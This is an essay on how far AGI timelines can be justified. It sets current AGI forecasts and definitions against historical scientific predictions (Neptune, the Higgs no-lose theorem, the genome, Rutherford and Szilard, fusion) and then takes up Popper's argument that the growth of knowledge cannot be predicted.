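# Predicting Scientific Discoveries and the Arrival of Artificial General Intelligence

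## What a prediction about artificial general intelligence claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, unlike a program that is good only at chess or translation. For decades, researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have predicted when AGI will arrive, and companies and governments now make large plans around the predicted dates. Such a forecast is called a timeline, and it can be a single year or a set of probabilities spread over many years. Long before AGI had a name, philosophers were arguing about how far anyone can foresee an invention.

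Recent predictions differ in strength. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) records a conversation of 27 November in which Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a 10–20% chance that within three years AI systems would be improving AI research in a runaway loop. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks the chance is over 50%. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027", as Lee notes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to score that prediction. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the end of 2026 as his date for AGI, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), a Chinese news report from August.

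Erdil's figure implies an 80–90% chance that the runaway loop does not happen in those three years, while "AGI 2027", as worded, does not allow for the possibility that AGI might not arrive.

### Possible, eventual, by this route, by this date

A prediction like "AGI 2027" makes several claims. The weakest is that AGI is possible, meaning that nothing in physics or in the nature of intelligence rules it out. A further claim is that somebody will eventually build it. The person making the prediction may also claim to know the method, for instance that scaling up today's large language models (programs that learn from huge bodies of text) will be enough. The prediction also gives a date, 2027.

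A prediction that AGI will arrive by a given date implies that it will arrive eventually, which in turn implies that it is possible. The reverse does not hold, so a person can be nearly certain that AGI is possible and still doubt that it will arrive by a particular date. Suppose someone is 95% sure that AGI is possible, 90% sure that people will build it if it is possible, and 40% sure that they will build it by 2035 if they ever do. Their probability of AGI by 2035 is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40, or about 34%. If they also give a 50% chance that an AGI built by 2035 would come from scaling up current models, their probability of AGI by that date and by that method is about 17%.

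People really do hold such combinations. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) is the work of writers who consider AGI possible, consider it likely, and say they have invested their careers in AI. They still put under 1% on an AGI that could do nearly all human work at human cost or less by 2043. (Odds of 99 to 1 against a date need as much support as odds of 99 to 1 in favour of one, and the same writers agree that it is prudent to avoid high confidence about uninvented technology.)

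A person can also be confident that artificial general intelligence will arrive without being confident about how. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, announced in 1983 that a technological "singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence, was inevitable. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people argue about AI's future, recounts that Vinge added that the process leading there "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". That position is coherent, but confidence that does not come from knowing a method needs another basis, which for Vinge was the growth of computer hardware.

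In a March 2025 survey by the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, 76% of 475 researchers thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling current approaches would achieve AGI, according to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026). The question was only about current approaches, so a respondent could give one of these answers and still expect another method to achieve AGI within ten years. News reports nonetheless often cite the figure as a reason to expect AGI late. The figure is also weak evidence about today's methods, because the respondents answered before the present generation of models existed.

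People can agree that AGI is coming and still disagree widely about when. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes an earlier debate between Erdil and Matthew Barnett, both then at the research group Epoch AI. Neither doubted that AGI would arrive, but Barnett expected AI to transform the economy in 10–15 years and Erdil in 30–35 or more. They differed mainly because they disagreed about agency, the ability to pursue a goal through a long series of steps. Erdil thought agency was a much harder problem than any specialised skill.

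### One body of evidence, several dates

The date also depends on what counts as AGI. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed the term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that a writer named Gubrud had already used it. The term has never had one fixed meaning. OpenAI's charter compares machines with people at "economically valuable work", while Google DeepMind's definition refers to "most cognitive tasks". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares the two and calls such company definitions "political instruments".

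Two numerical definitions show how much the choice of definition matters. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts psychologists' tests of human ability to each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. LEAP, a panel of experts and proven forecasters, uses a stricter standard, which Lee reports. The system must outdo the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times what a person costs. A machine that matched a well-educated adult in every domain but was only a mediocre lawyer would not meet LEAP's standard, nor would a superb lawyer that cost six times as much as a human one. LEAP's median date for AGI, published in June 2026, was 2050.

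Some of the distance between LEAP and the optimists must reflect real disagreement about progress, so a cleaner case helps. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) keeps the idea of scores in separate domains and changes only how to combine them. In place of the plain average it uses a family of averages:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores, and p controls how far strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of p make weak domains reduce the score more. Suppose a system scores 90 in nine domains and 10 in the tenth, say long-term memory. Its ordinary average is 82, but its score at p = −1 is 50. If each index then rose by ten points a year, the average would reach 100 in under two years and the p = −1 score in five, even though both start from the same test results.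 *A Definition of AGI* found a similarly uneven profile in the models of 2025, with long-term memory the weakest domain.

Forecasters can agree on a test and still disagree about what counts as passing it. In August 2026 Nvidia announced a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a program into unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. The underlying model, Claude Opus 5, scored 30.16% by itself. Nvidia left the model unchanged and built software around it, including a lasting memory and a supervisor that stepped in when the search became repetitive. François Chollet, who created the test, objected within hours that Nvidia had completed the public demonstration games, which is not the same as passing the benchmark. Which score belongs in a forecast also depends on whether "the system" means the model alone or the model with the software around it.

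In the spring and summer of 2026, people looking at much the same technology gave quite different dates for AGI. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that it had already arrived for many tasks. According to 凤凰网, he added that the industry had not even agreed on what intelligence is. Altman said AGI would arrive in December, while the LEAP panel said 2050. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and said it marked the beginning of the "AGI era". That claim is harder to check than a claim that AGI has arrived.

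Some theorists think no definition will fix this. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that "human-level" has no firm reference point, because people differ in schooling, culture and available tools, and nobody has settled which tasks to count. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats AGI as a contested concept that rival parties define to suit their own purposes, so the same system counts as AGI under one definition and not under another. That may be right for theory, but forecasters need less. LEAP's definition is arbitrary in places, such as its choice of five times the cost, but a panel of judges could apply it in 2050 and mostly agree. As Lee complains, nobody can do that with "AGI 2027".

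### Being sure and having reason to be

"Certain" has two relevant senses. A person is psychologically certain when they have no doubt, and epistemically certain when the evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt. A gambler can be psychologically certain of the next card with no evidence at all.

Most beliefs are not certain in either sense. Credence is the degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1. Erdil's credence in the runaway loop is between 0.1 and 0.2. Warrant is whatever makes a credence reasonable rather than merely felt, such as data, a tested theory, or a good record in similar cases. A low credence needs warrant as much as a high one. A confident tone is poor evidence of warrant when the speaker has something to gain. 凤凰网 links Altman's date to OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public in 2027. That does not make the date wrong, but it gives listeners a reason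 to ask for evidence besides his word.

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events occur. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of ten unrelated events. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about seven should happen. If only three do, the forecaster was probably overconfident, and if all ten do, probably underconfident. But ten is a small sample, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see exactly seven happen only about 27% of the time, and all ten about 3% of the time. With a hundred such forecasts, the count should fall between 61 and 79 about 95% of the time, which makes poor calibration much easier to detect.

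Under any one definition, AGI can arrive for the first time only once. If it comes in 2028, that will favour Kokotajlo's 50% over Erdil's 20% by a factor of two and a half, but it will not show that the first figure was right and the second wrong, because events with a 20% chance happen regularly. Checking calibration takes a set of forecasts by the same person or method. Predictions stated without a probability are easier to test in one respect, because each is wrong if the event does not happen. Benaich's team marked its own ten predictions from the previous year, requiring every condition in a prediction to hold, and found two right, five partly right and three wrong. That is far short of the ten out of ten that the predictions implied if taken at face value.

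### Inevitable or probable

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, sort the people who argue about AI's future by this same matter of confidence. "Transformationalists" hold that AGI is on the horizon and will remake society. The strong kind think this inevitable and the weak kind think it probable. Vinge was strong. By 1993 Vinge was relying on three mechanisms: technology keeps accelerating, intelligent machines build more intelligent ones, and competitors will stop at nothing to be first. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later wrote *Superintelligence*, was weak in a 2009 paper, which made the outcome depend on two conditions. Technological trends have to continue, and superintelligence has to be feasible. Bostrom thought both likely and neither guaranteed. (Karl Popper would have called Bostrom's version a conditional prediction and Vinge's a prophecy.)

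Sceptics divide similarly into weak sceptics, who make their own long-range forecasts but predict slower progress, and strong sceptics, who doubt that anyone can make useful long-range forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited an estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

Fisher and Severini contend that the camps disagree mostly because they hold different views about history and technological change, which technical knowledge of AI does not settle. They pick out three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether people could recognise it there, how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology, and whether innovation will keep overcoming the obstacles it meets. A long dispute between Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis illustrates the last. Kurzweil, an inventor, grants that each technology grows fast and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but holds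 that new technologies take over from old ones, so that overall progress stays exponential. Modis, whose own data went into Kurzweil's book, looks at much the same history and sees the middle of one large S-curve. Modis's method has also produced poor forecasts. A curve fitted in 2005 predicted that internet use would level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

The study is convincing about the strong position, since no experiment could show that progress is "destiny", Kurzweil's word for the singularity. On the weak position, it fairly objects that Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's reasoning but then took dates from surveys of researchers, many of whom may have already absorbed that reasoning. But the study seems to go too far in requiring anyone who believes AGI is near to show that the historical process stays much the same over the long term and that technology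 will keep growing exponentially. A forecast for 2029 only needs a few trends to hold for three more years. The question about biology also matters much less once AGI is defined by performance, because LEAP's judges could grade a machine's legal work without deciding whether the machine understands law.

Technical evidence bears most directly on the claims about method and date. Fisher and Severini list resource limits and computational plateaus among the technical questions. The disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo is also largely technical. They disagree about whether AI systems with a fixed stock of computer chips, and little new data from the world, could improve AI research fast enough to fit about ten years of progress into six months, and keep going. People can collect evidence on this question, and some have changed their minds because of it. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that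 hit math is coming for AI development*, describes moving within three months from expecting superintelligence in "the better part of a decade" or later to expecting it by 2030. The reasons were AI's advances in fields where answers can be checked, such as mathematics, and an assessment by the evaluation group METR, which spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic.

Erdil knows about these developments and still finds the evidence insufficient for a high credence. The measurements so far are of AI speeding up research that people still direct. Both forecasters have to extrapolate from these measurements to a loop that runs without people, which has no precedent.

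## When scientists have been right to be sure of a future discovery

Scientists have often predicted things nobody had yet seen, and a few times they were nearly sure and turned out to be right. In 1846 an astronomer wrote to tell a colleague where an unknown planet would be. Physicists argued for an enormously expensive collider partly by saying it was certain to find something new. Other scientists, some just as eminent, were sure of predictions that turned out to be wrong.

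### Neptune, and a planet that did not exist

By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was drifting away from the path they had calculated with Newton's law of gravity. Urbain Le Verrier, a French astronomer, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated that planet's position from the drift. He presented his results in Paris on 31 August 1846, then wrote to ask Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory to search for the planet. Galle found Neptune on 23 September, the day the letter arrived. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) gives the planet's observed longitude as 327°24′ and Le Verrier's prediction as 326°32′, a difference of 52 arcminutes, or less than two widths of the full moon.

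Galle knew what he was looking for because of the calculation. Other people had seen Neptune without realising it was a planet. *That Star Is Not on the Map* (2021) lists Galileo in 1613, Michel Lalande in the 1790s, and an observer in Munich twelve days before Galle. The book also calls the discovery "a lucky find", which is partly fair. Le Verrier had placed the planet about 36 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, when the true figure is 30, so his orbit gave roughly the right direction for only a few decades. Newton's law justified great confidence that something was pulling on Uranus, but rather less confidence that it would be found within a degree of the predicted position.

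Le Verrier later tried the same thing with Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from the calculations. *The contrivance of Neptune* (2016) recounts that he was unwilling to give up Newtonian gravity and predicted another planet, or at least a belt of smaller bodies, even closer to the sun. Astronomers searched for the planet for decades, but it does not exist. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's motion with general relativity, a new theory of gravity.

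A careful person in 1860 would have had trouble telling the good prediction from the bad one, because Le Verrier had made both by applying the same well-tested law in the same way. In both cases, the evidence implied only that either there was unseen matter or Newton's law needed correcting. Le Verrier left out the second possibility, and for Uranus the first happened to be correct.

### Why the collider had to find something

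The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which protons collide. Physicists hoped it would find the Higgs boson, a particle predicted in 1964 as part of an explanation of how other particles get their mass. Part of the case for building it was an argument that it would find something new even if the Higgs did not exist. Physicists call this a "no-lose theorem", which *Behind the Standard Model* (Wulzer, 2019) defines as a mathematical argument from established laws that ensures a discovery, provided that experiments reach a high enough energy.

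The argument starts from the rule that no probability can exceed one. Physicists calculate the probability that two colliding particles will scatter in a particular way by squaring a number called an amplitude, so the amplitude has a maximum size.

Now take two W bosons, the particles that carry the weak nuclear force. Experimenters had discovered them in 1983. Because a W boson has mass, it can vibrate along its direction of travel, which light cannot do. If physicists calculate how two W bosons vibrating in this way scatter off each other, and include only the particles known before the LHC, the amplitude keeps growing with energy. Chanowitz (2004), in *The No-Higgs Signal*, gives a simple case:

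a = E² / (16πv²)

Here E is the energy of the collision between the two W bosons and v is a constant of the weak force, about 246 GeV. (A GeV is a billion electronvolts, roughly the energy equivalent of one proton's mass.) The amplitude is about 0.08 at 500 GeV and 0.33 at 1,000 GeV, and it reaches the ceiling for this kind of amplitude, 0.5, at about 1,200 GeV. Above that, the results make no sense, so the calculation must be leaving out something that makes a difference at around that energy.

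The Higgs boson was one candidate. If two W bosons can exchange a Higgs, the calculation gains a second term that cancels the growth. By Chanowitz's formula, the amplitude then levels off near (m/1,800)², where m is the mass of the Higgs in GeV. For a Higgs of 125 GeV that is about 0.005, far below the ceiling. The other main possibility was that there is no such particle and W bosons start to interact strongly with each other at around 1,000 GeV, which would produce more pairs of them than the known theory allows. Chanowitz also considered models with an extra dimension of space, in which other particles cancel the growth. Any of these would have been a discovery, and Chanowitz wrote that there had to be "SOMETHING" (capitals in the original). On 4 July 2012 the LHC's two largest experiments announced a new particle with a mass of about 125 GeV, which proved to be the Higgs.

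The same reasoning had worked before. Physicists had expected the top quark, another fundamental particle, to be much lighter than it is, and they failed to find it at several colliders in a row. According to Wulzer, they never considered giving up, because without the top quark or some substitute, another amplitude would grow past its limit. Their wrong estimate of the mass led them to expect the discovery too early, but they were right that there was something to find.

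### Short of certainty

*BSM Lessons from the SM Higgs* (2015) calls a no-lose theorem "incontrovertible", and Wulzer writes of an "absolute guarantee" of discoveries at the LHC. Both statements came after the discovery of the Higgs. Physicists writing before it were justifiably more careful.

The mathematical argument was a little weaker than it looks. *Physics searches at the LHC* (2009) stresses that probabilities would not have exceeded one without a Higgs. Instead, the approximation physicists use in the calculation fails at 1,200 GeV, and nobody knew precisely how W bosons would behave above that energy. The review expected the effects to be large enough to see, and gave colliders "an excellent chance" of finding whatever was there.

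Experimenters could also have missed it. Chanowitz warned that seeing strong scattering would take the collider's full energy and a very large amount of data, and that realistic simulations of the search were "still in early days". *Strong WW interactions at the LHC*, also written before the collider ran, describes the worst case as difficult to observe "but not impossible". *From the LHC to Future Colliders* (2009) considers a Higgs that exists but decays in unusual ways, so that experimenters overlook it, as Galileo overlooked Neptune.

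The theorem predicted that physicists would find something if a collider reached this energy, but somebody still had to build the collider. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, which would have been more powerful than the LHC, after workers had dug part of the tunnel. In September 2008, nine days after the first beam went round the LHC, an electrical fault damaged dozens of magnets and stopped the machine for more than a year.

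Suppose a physicist in 2004 had given generous odds, invented here for illustration, of 99.9% that the theory still held at these energies, 97% that experimenters could see whatever was there, and 95% that the collider would work as designed. The product is about 92%. Someone who knew the detectors well might have argued for higher figures, especially since earlier measurements hinted at a light Higgs that would be fairly easy to find. But no reasonable set of figures multiplies to 100%, even though this is about as strong a case as science offers. Wulzer calls such theorems "absolutely exceptional".

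### Reading the genome

The Human Genome Project set out to read the complete sequence of human DNA. Scientists had good reason to expect it to succeed, because they already knew that the genome was about three billion chemical "letters" long, and Frederick Sanger had published a practical way to read such letters in 1977. When the project began in 1990, its planners allowed fifteen years, or an average of 200 million letters a year. They declared it finished in April 2003, two years early.

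This was less certain than it sounds, because in 1990 no laboratory could read DNA nearly fast or cheaply enough. The planners were counting on large improvements, and laboratories did most of the reading in the project's last few years, after the machines had become much faster. That part of the forecast was an extrapolation and could have failed. But at any point the planners could count how many letters the laboratories had read, work out the cost of each, and change the plan if progress was too slow or expensive.

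The date also depended on what "finished" meant. The 2003 sequence left out about 8% of the genome, mostly long repetitive stretches that the methods of the time could not piece together. Another group of scientists completed those in 2022. Some people also predicted that the genome would soon transform medicine. They had no comparable count of the work left to do, and medicine changed much more slowly than they expected.

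### Moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, spoke in Leicester about breaking up atoms. The next day's *Times*, quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in this process "was talking moonshine". *Nature*'s report of the meeting, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), also calls such hopes "the merest moonshine".

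Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read the *Times* article and soon thought of a way to do it. If a neutron could split an atom of some element, and each split released two more neutrons, the reaction would keep itself going. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to 12 September, the day after Rutherford's talk, although historians dispute the exact timing. The first working chain reaction ran on 2 December 1942.

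Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing, though people usually tell this as a story about a foolish expert. When experimenters fire protons at atoms, a single collision might release more energy than the proton brought in, but on average the process loses energy. A nucleus repels protons because both carry positive charge, so very few get in. His mistake was to generalize from this method, which he understood extremely well, to all possible methods. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, has no charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. The *Nature* report describes it as "certain" that the neutron would prove a powerful tool for research, a few sentences before his "moonshine" remark.

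Szilard had no good reason to be sure either. In a recollection reproduced in UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb*, he admits that he did not see how anyone would find an element that could sustain a chain reaction. On the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, calls Szilard's 1934 patent "kind of a confused mess". One version of the chain reaction relied on neutrons stuck together in pairs, which nobody had observed. Another used a reaction with beryllium that absorbs energy instead of releasing it. Chemists in Berlin did not discover fission, the splitting of uranium, until December 1938. Wellerstein thinks that a physicist in 1934 could reasonably have ignored the patent. That seems right, but it would not have justified ruling out atomic power, because in 1933 nobody had shown that it was impossible, even though nobody knew how to produce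 it.

Backreaction cites the historian John Jenkin, who reads Rutherford's remark differently. He argues that Rutherford saw the possibility clearly and deliberately played it down because he feared a new weapon. If Jenkin is right, the remark was never a forecast, though nobody in the audience could have known that.

### The sixth place of decimals

Albert Michelson, who measured the speed of light more accurately than anyone before him, warned in an 1894 address, *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, that it is "never safe" to suppose that physics has no more marvels in store. He then said it "seems probable that most of the grand underlying principles" were in place, and that progress would come mainly from more exact measurement, in "the sixth place of decimals". He is remembered as having announced that physics was nearly over, which is a stronger claim than the one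 he made.

Over the next three years physicists discovered X-rays, radioactivity and the electron. Yet in a 1903 book Michelson no longer hedged. He wrote that the more important fundamental laws and facts "have all been discovered" and that the chance of anything ever supplanting them was "exceedingly remote". Einstein published the special theory of relativity two years later.

So he grew more confident over nine years that should have made him less confident. It is hard to see what could have supported the 1903 claim, since even a perfect record of tests shows only that a law holds where people have tested it. His advice about where to look was much better. He urged physicists to push measurements to extremes, where the laws seem to have exceptions, and gave the discovery of Neptune as an example. He thought such exceptions would "almost surely" leave the law standing, but Mercury's orbit,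 an exception already known at the time, did not leave Newton's law of gravity standing.

### Supersymmetry and fusion

Many physicists expected the LHC to find more than the Higgs. The favourite candidate was supersymmetry, a theory in which every known particle has a heavier partner. They favoured it because it could explain why the Higgs is so light. In the standard calculations, any very heavy particles that exist push up the mass of the Higgs, so it can be as light as it is only if huge contributions cancel almost exactly. Supersymmetric partners would make them cancel automatically, provided the partners are not much heavier than about 1,000 GeV, which is within the LHC's range. The LHC has been colliding protons at high energy since 2010, and its experiments have found no such partners.

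This argument differs greatly from the one for the Higgs. The known theory gave impossible answers without a Higgs or a substitute, but it gives perfectly good answers without supersymmetry. Those answers depend on what looks like a strange coincidence, which is allowed. Wulzer notes that once experimenters had found the Higgs, no theorem guaranteed anything further at energies they could reach. There might be no new particles until energies billions of times higher, which Wulzer describes as "not just a logical possibility" but a successful account of the data so far. Similarly, Logan (2011) notes in *LHC Phenomenology* that something new must give mass to neutrinos, very light particles whose masses the standard theory did not explain, but that the LHC might not be able to detect it.

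The basic physics of fusion power was never in doubt, since fusion makes the sun shine. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, who presided over the first United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that within two decades somebody would find a way to control the release of fusion energy. Twenty years later no reactor came close to producing more energy than it used. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California produced about 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a fuel pellet using 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid.

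Some of the dates fusion researchers gave came with conditions. A 1976 US government plan projected a demonstration plant in around 1990 with maximum funding, and no plant at all if funding stayed level. The program did not get the maximum funding. But a lack of money does not explain every delay. When seven partners signed the agreement in 2006 to build ITER, a giant experimental reactor in France, they planned to switch it on in 2016. In 2024, its managers moved the start of research to 2034, which was again ten years away.

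### Four conditions

When scientists' confidence was justified, they had either a tested theory that entailed the result, or a known method and a way to measure the remaining work. Feedback on earlier predictions of the same kind also helped.

| Prediction | Tested theory entails it | Known method | Measurable remaining work | Feedback on similar predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune, 1846 | Yes, unless Newton's law fails | Yes | Yes, a small patch of sky | Long record for known planets |
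| Higgs or a substitute | Yes, given enough energy | Yes | Mostly: energy and data | W boson, top quark |
| Genome sequence | Not needed: the genome exists | Yes, but too slow in 1990 | Yes, letters read | Yes, every year |
| Atomic power, as of 1933 | No | No | No | None |
| Supersymmetry at the LHC | No | Yes | No, the masses could be anything | Earlier colliders found nothing |
| Fusion power | That fusion gives energy, yes; that a plant will work, no | In part | Poorly | Mostly missed dates |

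Feedback helps only people who act on it. After fusion researchers had missed several of their predicted dates, they should at least have predicted later and less precise ones.

### Judging the experts

The particle physicists who were right about the Higgs were largely the same people who expected supersymmetry, so asking who the real experts are isn't enough. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) explains how the same people can be skilled at some judgments and not others. Daniel Kahneman had spent a career showing how badly experts' intuitions can go wrong, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were remarkably good. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In their view, an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback.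 A nurse who senses that a baby is about to fall ill meets both conditions, but a long-term political forecaster meets neither. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's finding that experts were no better at such forecasts than ordinary newspaper readers.

They are especially skeptical of confidence. People feel sure when their evidence is consistent, whether or not it is good, so evidence that is "both redundant and flimsy" can make them very confident. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain he knew who would do well. He still felt certain after the training school's results showed that the predictions were nearly worthless.

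Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others that look similar. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will prosper and bad at judging whether its shares are cheap. Rutherford understood proton beams, but not every way of getting energy from atoms. An engineer who trains language models may learn within days whether a change has helped, and can get very good at predicting that, but gets almost no feedback on ten-year forecasts.

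Their conditions apply to intuition, however, and Le Verrier relied on a calculation that another astronomer could have checked line by line. A forecast that rests on an explicit derivation needs less of a track record. Most forecasts of an invention are partly derivation and partly a feeling about how long the engineering will take, and forecasters need the practice and feedback for the feeling.

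People outside the field usually cannot check the derivation either. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five things they can look at: the arguments that rival experts give, how many other experts agree, credentials and other appraisals, signs of bias, and track records. Goldman thinks track records may be the best. Laypeople can often check a record even in a subject they do not understand, because many claims become easy to check with time. For now, they have to rely on astronomers to know whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anybody there can look up and see. Eclipses happen often enough to build up a record, which Popper attributed to the unusual regularity of the solar system. Great discoveries mostly do not, so the best a layperson can do is check the smaller predictions made along the way, as anyone could with the genome.

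Agreement among experts is easy to overrate. Suppose an expert is four times as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false. Someone who thought the claim 50% likely should raise that to 80% after hearing the endorsement. If a second, equally good expert independently reaches the same view, the odds become 16 to 1, or about 94%. But Goldman shows that if the second expert is as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right, the second endorsement adds nothing and the probability stays at 80%. Thousands of physicists expected supersymmetry, but they were largely relying on the same argument about the mass of the Higgs.

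On bias, Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A whole field can be biased in the same way if it depends on impressing the same funders. But this is only a reason to examine its arguments more closely. For example, the physicists who put forward the no-lose theorem badly wanted a collider, and the theorem was still sound.

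### Artificial general intelligence

No tested theory entails that AGI will arrive by any particular date. The human brain is good evidence that general intelligence is physically possible, but something possible can still be very far from being discovered. According to Wulzer, for example, physics has one remaining no-lose theorem, that the present theory of particles and gravity must break down somewhere below about 10¹⁹ GeV, so there is something new to find. That is hundreds of trillions of times the energy of the LHC, and physicists may never observe the new physics.

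The remaining work is only partly measurable. Scores such as GPT-5's 57% on the ten-domain test of general intelligence are a bit like a count of the DNA letters read so far in sequencing a genome. But one letter is about as hard to read as another, at least until the repetitive stretches, and nobody knows whether the last 20 points on the test are as hard as the first 20 or a hundred times harder. Even with the genome, the last 8% took longer to read than everything before it.

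AI researchers get better feedback than Szilard did, because they make many short-range predictions that can be checked within months. A good record on these predictions is some evidence of forecasting skill, but by Kahneman and Klein's reasoning, that skill does not automatically extend to forecasting AGI.

How sure forecasters can be about AGI depends mostly on how much of the method people already have. If Kokotajlo is right that AI systems can soon take over AI research and keep improving it, then people already have most of the method, and AGI is a bit like the genome in 1990, a large job that gets faster as the tools improve. If AGI also needs an idea that nobody has had, forecasters are closer to Szilard at the traffic light, who could describe what the missing element would have to do but could not know whether it existed or when anyone would find it.

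## Popper's argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that anyone who tries to predict the growth of science is in much the same position as Szilard. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he claimed to have shown, "for strictly logical reasons", that nobody can predict the future course of history, because history depends on what people will learn.

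### Historicism

Popper used "historicism" to mean the view that the main aim of social science is to predict the course of history, and that social scientists can do so by finding the laws, patterns or trends beneath it. His main example was Marxism. In *Capital*, Marx set out to find the economic law that governs how modern society develops, and he thought this law would bring capitalism to an end. As Popper (1962) reconstructs it in *Conjectures and Refutations*, the reasoning behind such claims is that astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead, so a social scientist in 1780 who knew half as much about society as the Babylonians knew about the sky should have been able to predict the French Revolution. On this view, politicians could do no more than ease the "birthpangs" of whatever was coming.

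Popper was briefly a Marxist in 1919, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. In a late interview he called the belief that socialism was inevitable a trap. On this view, anyone who resisted socialism shared the blame for the deaths their resistance caused, so people felt a duty to help bring it about. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion* quotes the interview and argues that longtermism, which gives the far future priority over the present, contains the same trap.

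Scholars dispute whether Marx held the view that Popper attacked. The philosopher Richard Hudelson, whose reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argues that Marx rejected many of the tenets on Popper's list. Herbert Marcuse complains in his 1959 review, *Historical Laws*, that Popper built his picture of historicism selectively to link it with totalitarianism. They may be right about Marx, but Popper's argument, if sound, would still refute historicism.

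### The five steps

The preface gives the argument in outline:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history, a social science that would predict historical development in the way that theoretical physics predicts motion.
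5. So historicists are aiming at something impossible, and historicism collapses.

Popper called the second step decisive. He thought nearly everyone would accept the first, including people who see ideas as mere by-products of material conditions. Marcuse objected that history also shapes the growth of knowledge. It does, and if economic conditions fully determined which discoveries people made, a good enough theory of the economy would predict them. But that would make the second step false, so Marcuse would still have to answer Popper's reasons for it.

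The first step does matter for some theories of history. McDonough's *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* holds that Popper's argument refutes Marx but not Oswald Spengler, who wrote *The Decline of the West*. Spengler compared civilisations to living things. If a civilisation aged like an organism, whatever its scientists discovered, unpredictable discoveries would not invalidate a forecast of its decline. Popper's five steps do not rule out that civilisations age this way, though one can doubt that they do.

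The third step also does not follow from the second alone. An insurer can predict fairly well how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Discoveries might similarly be unpredictable one by one but have a predictable effect in total. Popper therefore needs at least some discoveries whose effects do not average out, and these are easy to find. A military planner in 1930 with an excellent theory of states and armies would still have failed to predict how the war against Japan ended, because nobody discovered fission until 1938.

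Popper wrote that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. It therefore has little bearing on a forecast of next year's school enrolments, but it does apply to a forecast of an invention, because the invention would itself be new knowledge.

### Knowing today what we shall know tomorrow

Popper supported the second step in two ways. The shorter argument is that if human knowledge grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If somebody in 1900 had predicted the special theory of relativity in full, with its equations and the reasons for believing them, that person would already have had the theory, and Einstein would not have been the first to discover it in 1905.

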